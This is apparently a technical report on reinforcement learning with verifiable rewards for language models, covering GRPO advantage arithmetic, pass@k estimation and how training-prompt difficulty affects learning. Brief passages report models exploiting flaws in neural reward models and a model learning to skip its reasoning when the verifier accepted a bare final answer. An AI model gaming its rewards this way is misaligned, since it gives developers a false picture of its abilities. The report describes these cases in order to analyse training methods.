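# What reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can and cannot teach about tasks a model does not yet solve

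## What is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and what does "out of reach" mean?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training large language models. The model attempts a problem many times, a computer program scores each attempt by checking its answer, and training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics, programming and other tasks with a definite right answer. Much of its appeal is that nobody has to write solutions for the model to copy or grade its work by hand.

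RLVR relies on the model succeeding at least some of the time, so hard tasks raise three questions. The first is which problems provide any training signal. The second is what the model learns from that signal, since researchers dispute whether RLVR adds abilities or mostly makes existing ones more reliable. The third is what the answers mean for people who have to evaluate or supervise AI on tasks near the limit of what it can do.

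### A language model as a source of samples

Given a piece of text, called the prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the picks are random, two runs on the same prompt usually give different answers. The model therefore has a distribution of possible answers to a problem, and some share of that distribution may be correct. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The higher a setting called the temperature, the more often the software picks unlikely tokens.

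The probabilities come from training, which usually happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it to imitate example answers. In *Tülu 3*, a fully open recipe for these later stages, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) followed fine-tuning with preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers with the better one marked, and put RLVR last. Other developers use a different order. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the developers suspected human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would explore. In this report, "starting model"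 means the model as it is when reinforcement learning begins, whatever training came before.

### Sampling, checking, updating

Lambert and colleagues gave RLVR its name. The established practice at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict people's preferences and scores the rollouts. They replaced the reward model with a verifier, an automatic checker that returns a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. The trainer takes a batch of prompts, samples rollouts from the current model, runs the verifier on each one, updates the model's weights towards the rewarded rollouts, and repeats the process with the updated model. Training usually also includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

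The training set held about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, where the verifier extracted the final answer and compared it with the known one. The other half were instructions with checkable constraints, each type with its own small checking function. In 2024 RLVR was a final step in training, and its gains were modest. On the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, accuracy on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the average over the whole test suite rose only from 64.4 to 64.8.

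Verifiers can be stricter than an answer match. For code, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program and compare its output with the expected output. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses a formal-verification toolchain, software that checks a proof that a program meets its specification. But in mathematics the verifier typically checks only the final answer, so a rollout that reaches the right number through a faulty argument receives the full reward.

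Most published RLVR work now uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and makes each one more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the group's average. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a less compute-intensive form of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO needs an extra network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. *DeepSeekMath* still used a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1*, in January 2025, paired GRPO with rule-based verifiers, partly because its developers had seen models exploit the flaws of neural reward models in large-scale training. They trained a model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step. Its average single-attempt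 score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which made RLVR look like more than a finishing step.

By autumn 2026, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues were calling GRPO "the dominant algorithm for RLVR" in *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), and *Hierarchical Credit Assignment for RLVR on Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Geometry* (2026) describes group-based methods in much the same terms. Two popular variants of GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, change other parts of the update but keep the comparison within a group (*AEM*, 2026). GRPO also remains in large-scale use. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used it to train a separate specialist model for each domain, then merged more than ten of these specialists by training a single model to match their outputs. This evidence comes from research papers and a developer that releases its models' weights, so it gives little indication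 of what closed laboratories run.

### Pass rate and pass@k

The pass rate, p, is the probability that one rollout from a given model solves a given prompt. It depends on both the model and the prompt, so the same prompt can have a pass rate of 0.9 for one model and 0.001 for another. It also changes as a model trains.

If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The average of this last probability over a test set is called pass@k. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it to measure Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, on 164 hand-written problems with unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each, and 70.2% when it was given 100 samples per problem and only one had to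 be correct. It could therefore solve many of the problems it failed on the first attempt, but with a low probability per attempt.

In practice nobody knows p, so evaluators have to estimate pass@k from samples. Chen and colleagues draw n rollouts per problem, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The top of the fraction counts the selections of k rollouts that contain only failures, and the bottom counts all selections of k rollouts. The fraction is therefore the share of possible k-sized draws with no success in them.

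Suppose 200 rollouts on one problem include a single success. The estimate of pass@1 is 1/200, or 0.005. The estimate of pass@100 is 0.5, because half of all possible sets of 100 rollouts from the 200 include the successful one. Chen and colleagues prove that this estimator is right on average. They also show that a simpler method, putting the observed pass rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives estimates that are too low on average. Here the simpler method gives 0.39. If the true pass rate is 0.005, the true pass@100 is also 0.39, but over many repetitions of the 200-rollout experiment the simpler method averages only about 0.33, while the estimator averages 0.39. A single experiment is still very noisy. In about 37% of experiments, all 200 rollouts would fail and both methods would estimate pass@100 as zero.

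A high pass@k is not enough to make a model useful, because someone still has to find a correct rollout among the k. A version of Codex with further fine-tuning produced at least one working program within 100 samples for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues picked the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, without running the tests, it worked for 44.5% of the problems.

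A larger k also makes it more likely that a model reaches a correct answer by luck. Passing a full set of unit tests by accident is very unlikely, but a wrong derivation can easily produce the right integer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked the reasoning by hand for problems their models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model answered 25 such problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one rollout contained sound reasoning. On the much harder AIME, the count was five out of six, leaving aside one ambiguous case. This suggests that most of these successes were not just lucky guesses, though the sample is very small.

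### Three senses of "out of reach"

People say that a problem is out of reach for a model and can mean quite different things by it.

In the strongest sense, a task is out of reach when the model's probability of answering correctly is exactly zero. This is almost never true of a standard language model, because it gives every token some probability. Yue and colleagues point out that even picking tokens uniformly at random would eventually find a correct solution, given an astronomical number of tries. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of hitting one particular 100-token answer that way is 1 in 10^500, so this makes no difference in practice. Sampling settings can make the probability exactly zero. Many evaluators discard the least likely tokens before each draw. Yue and colleagues keep only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. The model then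 cannot produce an answer that needs a discarded token, although it could under looser settings. A length limit similarly rules out answers that are too long. During R1-Zero's training, the developers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at around step 8,200, and performance jumped.

A weaker claim, and one that evaluators can test, is that the model did not solve the problem within a stated number of samples. Yue and colleagues use budgets such as 128 or 1,024. Here the budget carries most of the meaning, as the chance of at least one success shows:

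| Pass rate | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 17% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 39% | 99.4% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.16% | 1.0% | 9.7% |

The first two rates come from real problems that Chen and colleagues give as examples for Codex, and the third is made up. An evaluator who sampled 16 attempts at the second problem would probably conclude that the model can't solve it, but one who sampled 1,024 would almost certainly see the model solve it.

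A run of failures does limit how high the pass rate can be. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest pass rate p compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same exact limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the limit is roughly 3/n once n is above about 30. The pass rate could still be as high as 2.3% after 128 failures and 0.3% after 1,024. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no harm occurred in a small trial, and it is the same mistake to conclude that a model cannot solve a problem because it produced no solution in a small sample.

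The bound also applies to only one problem at a time. If all 164 problems in a benchmark had success rates exactly at the bound, about eight would show no success by chance. A claim that a problem is out of reach should therefore include the number of attempts, and preferably the temperature, length limit and prompt. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts.

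In the third and loosest sense, a problem is out of reach if no rollout solved it during a particular training run. This is often much weaker evidence than a dedicated evaluation, because training spreads its samples over many prompts. R1-Zero's training made 1.6 passes through its question set with 16 rollouts per question each time, or about 26 attempts per question on average. Even if the model had stayed fixed, 26 straight failures would be compatible with a pass rate of nearly 11%. The model also changed throughout the run, so early failures don't measure the final model's pass rate.

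These distinctions make no difference to training when every attempt in a group fails. If a prompt has a pass rate of 5%, all sixteen attempts in a group will fail 44% of the time, and GRPO can learn no more about solving the prompt from that group than from sixteen failures on a prompt the model could never solve.

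## Why does a prompt that is always or never solved give no gradient?

GRPO scores each rollout by comparing its reward with the group's average. If every rollout in a group gets the same reward, every score is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the gradient. The same arithmetic also governs how much a model can learn from a prompt it solves only occasionally.

### From rewards to an update

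Suppose that a group has G rollouts and that rollout i earns a reward r_i. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the advantage of that rollout is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

For each rollout, the trainer also computes the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction to change the weights to make that rollout more likely. It multiplies each gradient by the rollout's advantage, averages the results over the group, and moves the weights a small step in the direction of the average. This makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The full objective also caps how far one update can change a token's probability, but every reward term is still multiplied by the advantage, so a rollout with zero advantage adds nothing to the gradient through these terms.

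In a group of 8 rollouts with rewards of 1 or 0, one success gives a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. With four successes, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. In general, when k of G rollouts succeed, each success gets √((G − k)/k) and each failure gets −√(k/(G − k)). *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact numbers depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G when computing it, for example, changes 2.65 to 2.47.

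If none of the eight rollouts succeed, or all of them do, they form a zero-variance group. Every reward equals the mean, so the top of the fraction is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the bottom to avoid dividing by zero, and the advantage is exactly zero. The trainer uses compute to generate eight rollouts, then multiplies all eight gradients by zero.

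### How often a group is mixed

If a prompt has pass rate p, a group of G sampled responses will be all successes with probability p^G and all failures with probability (1 − p)^G. Only a mixed group provides a signal, and the chance of getting one is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
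| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

*DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves the formula for the pass rate to estimate how hard a prompt can be before it stops being informative. It calculates that all rollouts fail in half of the groups when the pass rate is about 8% with 8 rollouts per group, or about 1% with 64.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) notes that eight rollouts can only give measured success rates of 0/8, 1/8 and so on up to 8/8. A prompt with an actual pass rate of 0.001 therefore looks the same as an impossible one more than 99% of the time. When a rollout does succeed, the measured rate is at least 12.5%.

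### Why learning is slow near zero even with large groups

Enough rollouts would fix only part of the problem, although the table suggests they would fix all of it. The average update over all the groups the model might produce shows this.

Leave out the division by the standard deviation for now. The average update then points along ∇p, the gradient of the pass rate, which is the direction that raises p fastest. Write g₊ for the average log-probability gradient over correct rollouts and g₋ for the average over incorrect ones. The pass rate is the sum of the probabilities of all correct rollouts, and the gradient of any probability is that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so ∇p = p·g₊. The probabilities of all rollouts always add up to 1, so the average log-probability gradient over everything the model might write is zero: p·g₊ + (1 − p)·g₋ = 0. Putting the two together gives

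∇p = p(1 − p)(g₊ − g₋)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a prompt the model solves half the time, 0.0099 at a pass rate of 0.01, and about 0.001 at a pass rate of 0.001. It is just as small near p = 1, but the model has little left to learn there. The factor is not an exact measure of learning speed because g₊ − g₋ also differs between prompts.

Group size hardly changes the average update. When each reward is compared with the mean of its group of G rollouts, the average update is (1 − 1/G)∇p, so going from 8 rollouts to 64 takes eight times as much compute but makes the average update only 12.5% larger. Larger groups mainly reduce noise, replacing occasional large updates with small updates most times the model trains on the prompt.

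In a toy model, suppose the pass rate p is a logistic function of one parameter and training follows ∇p exactly, as it would with infinitely large groups. Raising p from 0.1% to 50% then takes about 76 times as long as raising it from 10% to 50%.

### Why a rare success counts heavily

Dividing by the standard deviation partly offsets this slowness. When successes are rare, the rewards vary little, so the divisor is small and a success gets a large advantage. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) uses the true mean p and the true standard deviation √(p(1 − p)) in the formula. The advantage is then √((1 − p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure, or about +9.95 and −0.10 at p = 0.01. GRPO mostly reinforces successes on hard prompts and mostly penalises failures on easy ones.

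*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives the average effect of this division. It multiplies ∇p by roughly 1/√(p(1 − p)), so GRPO in effect maximizes 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p. The factor in the average update becomes √(p(1 − p)). In the toy model, starting from 0.1% then takes about 12 times as long as starting from 10%, compared with 76 times without the division.

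Researchers disagree about whether this extra weight is desirable. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls it a "question-level difficulty bias" and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, also omits it, because dividing makes the advantage of a success grow without limit as p approaches zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the weighting as a consequence of the objective GRPO maximizes. Both versions' objectives are maximized when every prompt is solved, but they weight prompts differently during training. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such rescaling to the plain pass rate, and expect the best choice to vary by task.

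The weight grows without limit only in the large-group formula. Groups in practice are small, so the difficulty bias is much milder than that formula suggests. The largest advantage that a success can get in a group of G is √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for 8 rollouts. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that when the pass rate is below 1/G, a mixed group always understates the advantage, because a single success already puts the group's mean at 1/G or more. Davis and Recht also give an exact expression for finite groups. For 8 rollouts, it puts the average weight on ∇p at about 1.86 when p is 0.5 and at no more than 2.65 however small p gets. The hardest prompts therefore get at most about 1.4 times the weight of medium ones, whereas the large-group formula gives nearly 16 times at p = 0.001. With 64 rollouts, the limit is about four times.

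### Do other algorithms avoid the problem?

RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group from each rollout's reward. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the result equals GRPO's advantage without the division by the standard deviation, multiplied by G/(G − 1). It is therefore also zero when every rollout in the group gets the same reward.

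REINFORCE, the 1992 algorithm behind most of these methods, in its simplest form multiplies each response's gradient by its reward. Eight failures with reward 0 again produce no update. Eight successes with reward 1 do produce an update, which makes each of those responses more likely. But if the model always solves the prompt, these updates average to zero over repeated samples, so they change the model's weights without tending to improve the pass rate.

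Giving failures a reward of −1 changes nothing in GRPO, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. In plain REINFORCE, it makes every sampled failure less likely, but the probability they lose can go to other wrong outputs. In Luo and colleagues' analysis of a single token, the update lowers the score of the sampled token and raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, whether or not they are correct. If one wrong token has a probability of 30%, another wrong token 69% and the correct token 1%, a small penalty on the first makes the correct token less likely too, because the second wrong token gains so much.

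Averaged over many failures, penalties do push the model in the right direction. The equations above imply that the average push from penalising a failure is p/(1 − p) times the average push from rewarding a success, where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.001, it is about a thousandth as large, so the randomness of individual failures easily hides it. At a pass rate of zero, it is zero. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a mild form of penalising failures by replacing the group's success rate with an estimate that never reaches 0 or 1. After 16 failures the estimate is 1/18, so every rollout gets a slightly negative advantage. This raised the average accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 31.8% to 32.2%.

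PPO with a learned value function behaves much like the penalty. If the value network predicts a 20% chance of success and every rollout fails, each rollout gets a negative advantage and the weights change. As the network learns that rollouts on this prompt always fail, its prediction drops to zero and the updates shrink. Until then, the updates may do harm. *Action Guidance* (2020), on agents that play real-time strategy games, reports that some agents failed to learn useful policies, and suggests that too many updates on zero-reward episodes made them settle early on a narrow set of actions. It proposes skipping those updates.

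*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any bounded reward, the size of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its reward raised to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the model and the length of its answers. The same bound holds for PPO at the start of each iteration. For a pass-or-fail reward, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model solves the prompt, so the bound shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt that contributes almost nothing to that gradient still has almost no share in the update. Razin and colleagues also tried a higher learning rate, a higher temperature and a bonus for varied output, and found all three inadequate.

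Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested the point directly. Their task was to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. On small graphs with three branches of three nodes, the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time, and all four algorithms they tried learned the task. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, the model never produced a correct path, and all four stayed at zero. One was Dr. GRPO, and the other three add features meant to help when rewards are sparse:

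- VinePPO scores each reasoning step by sampling continuations from before and after it. Every continuation failed, so every step scored zero.
- Progress Rewards scores steps using a second model. With a second model that could often solve the task, half or more of the steps did get a non-zero score, but the trained model's answers often degenerated into repetition.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for at least one success among several attempts. When nearly every attempt fails, its weights on failures become very large. In a follow-up on medium-sized graphs, these pushed the model into repeating the same characters.

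The experiment used one small model and one artificial task, but the failures fit the theory. The model did learn the hard graphs once the training set also included suitable easier ones, so training on other prompts can help a model solve a prompt that gives no gradient of its own.

The model can still be updated when the advantage is zero, because the usual penalty for drifting from the reference copy, known as the KL penalty, does not depend on the reward. On a zero-variance group, it still pulls the model back towards the reference. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, warn that this could cause unlearning on hard prompts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect by training on 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved either every time or never in 512 rollouts. The advantages vanished and the penalty dominated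 the update. The pull is absent at the start of training, when the model and the reference are identical, and in runs that set the penalty to zero.

### How many prompts give no signal in real runs?

In the extreme case, a whole run can give no gradient. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of failed and successful training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The base model could not do the task, so every group failed.

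More often, part of the training set gives no signal. Agrawal, Liu and Huang trained two Qwen2.5 models with eight rollouts per prompt and measured the share of prompts with no correct rollout. They used MATH, a set of competition problems, and DAPO-MATH, a harder collection.

| Model size | Training set | Before training | After one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
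| 1.5 billion | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| 7 billion | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| 7 billion | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

Training barely reduced these shares, and the larger model did only slightly better than the smaller one. Some of the failures may be truncated answers, since the main training runs limited rollouts to 512 tokens for the small model and 2,048 for the large one.

*I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the expected share of all-failure groups is the average of (1 − p)^G over the prompts, which can be far higher than (1 − p)^G at the average pass rate. If every MATH prompt had the same pass rate, a share of 39.9% would imply a pass rate of about 11%. But the small model scored 39.8% on a MATH test set after GRPO training, so many prompts must have pass rates near zero while many others have high ones.

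Tasks that take many steps show a similar pattern. *Selective Rollout* (2026) trains an agent on simulated household tasks, and an average of 42% of its groups had zero variance. The share varied between 10% and 90% from one iteration to the next and slowly declined overall.

How much these groups hold back the final model is harder to determine. Zhang, Han and colleagues compared two versions of GRPO at many points in training and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of prompts with no correct rollout and relative test performance. But a better model leaves fewer prompts unsolved anyway, so the correlation would appear even if those prompts did no harm. Their own method, AERO, tests the effect more directly by spending extra rollouts on prompts that have failed so far. It cut the share of prompts with no success from 33.6% to 26.1% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 24.4%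 to 17.8% on a 7-billion one. Average accuracy rose only from 34.0% to 34.5% on the smaller model, which could easily be chance, and from 46.9% to 48.0% on the larger. AERO also discards many rollouts before the update, which roughly halves the total compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving fewer prompts unsolved.

If a share z of prompts produces no correct rollout, a trainer who wants a full batch of the remaining prompts has to sample 1/(1 − z) times as many. That is about 1.5 times as many when z is 33.6%, and nearly six times as many at 82.9%, the small model's starting share on DAPO-MATH. Filtering out the failed groups afterwards keeps them from diluting the update, but the trainer has already used the compute to generate their rollouts.

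## How does the choice of prompt difficulty shape what the model learns?

Under GRPO, a model learns little or nothing from prompts with pass rates near 0 or 1, so many developers choose, order or weight their training prompts by pass rate. This practice, called difficulty curation, saves compute and also affects what the model learns. The same amount of training can make the model reliable on problems it has partly mastered or raise its success rate on problems it rarely solves, and these improvements show up in different measurements.

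### Filtering and resampling

The simplest method is to sample several rollouts per prompt before training and remove prompts whose success rate falls outside a chosen range. Technical reports on open models from 2026 agree on removing prompts that the model always solves, but they differ on how to treat prompts it never solves. *Act Wisely* (2026), on a model that works with images and tools, keeps only prompts with both successes and failures among eight rollouts. *TACO* (2026), on a similar model, removes only those with eight successes out of eight. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) discards problems with a 100% success rate and undersamples those with 0%. *P1-VL* (2026), on a model for physics olympiads, uses 72 rollouts per problem and drops problems with a pass rate above 0.7. It handles problems with a pass rate of zero separately, because they may be either hard or malformed.

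The number of rollouts affects how many hard but solvable prompts a filter discards. A model with a 5% pass rate on a prompt has a 66% chance of failing all eight rollouts, so a filter like the one in *Act Wisely* would discard about two thirds of such prompts. With 72 rollouts, only 2.5% of these prompts would look unsolvable.

A filter also goes out of date as the model improves. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, reports that the number of prompts with perfect accuracy kept growing during training, so fewer prompts contributed to each update. Its remedy, dynamic sampling, discards every group whose rollouts all succeeded or all failed and draws new prompts until the batch contains only mixed groups. This takes extra rollouts, but the model reached the same performance sooner. The extra rollouts can add little time to each batch, because a few very long rollouts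 usually determine how long it takes.

Plain GRPO and dynamic sampling both bias training towards a narrow band of medium prompts, because hard prompts rarely give a group with both correct and incorrect answers. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises dynamic sampling for this bias, but the groups that dynamic sampling discards would have contributed nothing. Discarding them therefore leaves the balance between prompts unchanged, and each update averages over more useful groups. To shift the balance, *Reinforce-Ada* gives harder prompts more rollouts, while *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling and increases the advantage of rare correct answers on hard prompts.

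### Easy-to-hard schedules

A curriculum changes prompt difficulty during training, usually from easy to hard. *P1-VL* starts with its ceiling of 0.7 and lowers it in steps, so that moderately easy problems drop out and the model spends more of its training on hard ones. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) varies the amount of computation instead. Its model can run text through the same layers several times, and during RLVR the trainer tends to run prompts with low pass rates through them more times.

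*CLPO* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also changes the prompts themselves. It sorts problems by the model's current pass rate, then has the model simplify the hard ones and reword the medium ones. The answers stay the same, so the verifier still works. The model is also rewarded for a rewrite according to how much it raises the pass rate. On Qwen3-8B, average single-attempt accuracy over eight benchmarks was 10.2 points higher than with GRPO and 7.75 points higher than with DAPO. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from matching difficulty to the model, since the method also adds new versions of the problems and trains the model to write them.

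### Weighting prompts by pass rate

A trainer can also keep every prompt and change the weight on each prompt's ∇p, the gradient of its pass rate. Dr. GRPO weights all prompts about equally, while GRPO somewhat favours those with pass rates near 0 or 1.

MaxRL, which *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces, aims for a weight of 1/p. The idea comes from supervised learning, which usually maximizes the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. The gradient of log p is ∇p/p, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 gets 50 times the weight of one with a pass rate of 0.5. Expanding the logarithm as a series connects this weight to pass@k:

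∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. MaxRL keeps as many as its rollouts allow, which is seven terms for a group of eight. In code, the change from GRPO is a single line that divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. For a group of eight rollouts, the advantages of a success and a failure are then:

| Successes in the group | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | MaxRL |
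|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +0.88 / −0.13 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +7 / −1 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.13 / −0.88 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.14 / −1 |

Because the series stops after seven terms, the hardest prompts get at most about 3.5 times the weight of a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5, compared with 1.4 times under GRPO. A group with no successes still produces no update.

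After 1,000 training steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks with two Qwen3 base models, which had 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, it improved pass@k over both the starting model and the GRPO-trained one. But it can be slower at first. When a much smaller model trained repeatedly on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, GRPO reached its best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook it only after about 30.

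### Which problems improve single-attempt accuracy?

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tests the effect of difficulty more directly by training separate models on easy, medium and hard problems. The researchers sampled eight rollouts for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH and called a problem easy if all eight succeeded, hard if none did, and medium otherwise. They then trained with GRPO and measured pass@1 on five mathematics benchmarks.

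Among the separate splits, medium problems helped the most, easy ones gave smaller but steady gains, and hard ones helped the least. Training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full dataset. The detailed results include a set called "medium@8", which the paper defines both with and without the easy problems. The table uses the definition that includes them, which fits how the researchers built that series of sets.

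| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Solved 8 times out of 8 | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Solved at least once | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Never solved in 8 | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |

The advantage over the full dataset is less than one point for every model, too small to mean much. One of the five benchmarks, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer there raises the average by 0.67 points. The paper also gives the full-data result for the smallest model as 36.7 in another table, a discrepancy twice as large as the gain. No training set improved the DeepSeek model. There is much clearer evidence that hard problems alone help little, since training on them left the two Qwen models within about a point of where they started, while the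 full dataset added 6.7 and 10.6 points. The safest reading is that the hard problems could be removed with little or no loss in pass@1.

The researchers also trained the smallest model on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each split. Averaging the published scores over the five benchmarks gives 35.1 for the easy problems, 35.5 for the medium ones and 32.6 for the hard ones, compared with 31.1 for the starting model. The hard problems produced both the best and the worst of the thirty runs, with averages of 39.8 and 26.0, and the model never earned a reward on three of them. The problem used in the best run was probably not very hard, since the model's reward on it was already 0.43 at the start of training. At that pass rate, the model would fail eight times in a row only about 1% of the time.

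Some of the damage came from the model learning to skip its reasoning. On one geometry problem, it sometimes wrote only the final answer, 40, and the verifier accepted it. Training on this problem cut the average response from 511 tokens to 46 within 58 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem test set, fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Most of the shortening happened in the first 20 steps, before accuracy dropped, so response length could serve as an early warning. A problem like this can do more harm than one the model never solves, because a lucky success produces an update that makes the model more likely to skip its reasoning.

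The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see what changed inside the model. This second network represents the model's internal activity as features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers scored each feature by how selectively it responded to words associated with reasoning. Training on single easy problems strengthened features for the equals sign and short statements of a result. Medium problems strengthened features for words such as "substituting" and "simplifying", and hard problems strengthened features for connecting words such as "therefore" and "so".

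Training on the whole hard split produced 35 reasoning features that did not appear with the other splits, compared with 5 for the easy split and 4 for the medium one. A few of the 35 relate to assumptions and implications, which a harder proof might need, but the researchers consider most of the uninterpretable ones statistical artefacts. The analysis fits the idea that hard problems can teach a model to sound as if it is reasoning, but it can't establish this because words like "therefore" appear in both valid and invalid arguments.

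### Which problems improve coverage?

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable view of hard problems in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They also trained on MATH, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but measured pass@128 after 512 steps.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
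| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on easy problems lowered pass@128 on all three benchmarks. Training on hard ones raised it on two, although the gain on MATH-500 is a single problem, and each configuration ran only once. In a repeat with a Llama model of similar size, training on hard problems lowered pass@128 from 61.0 to 57.8 on OlympiadBench and from 91.3 to 89.1 on MATH-500, and left Minerva about the same. Training on the full dataset did worse than training on the hard problems on every benchmark, with 50.4 on OlympiadBench and 83.4 on MATH-500. These results are fairly good evidence that hard problems preserve coverage better than a mixed set, at least for these two models, but not that they increase it.

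Between 512 and 2,048 steps of training on the hard problems, the Qwen model solved more of the problems that the starting model had never solved, but its overall pass@128 fell because it forgot how to solve easier ones.

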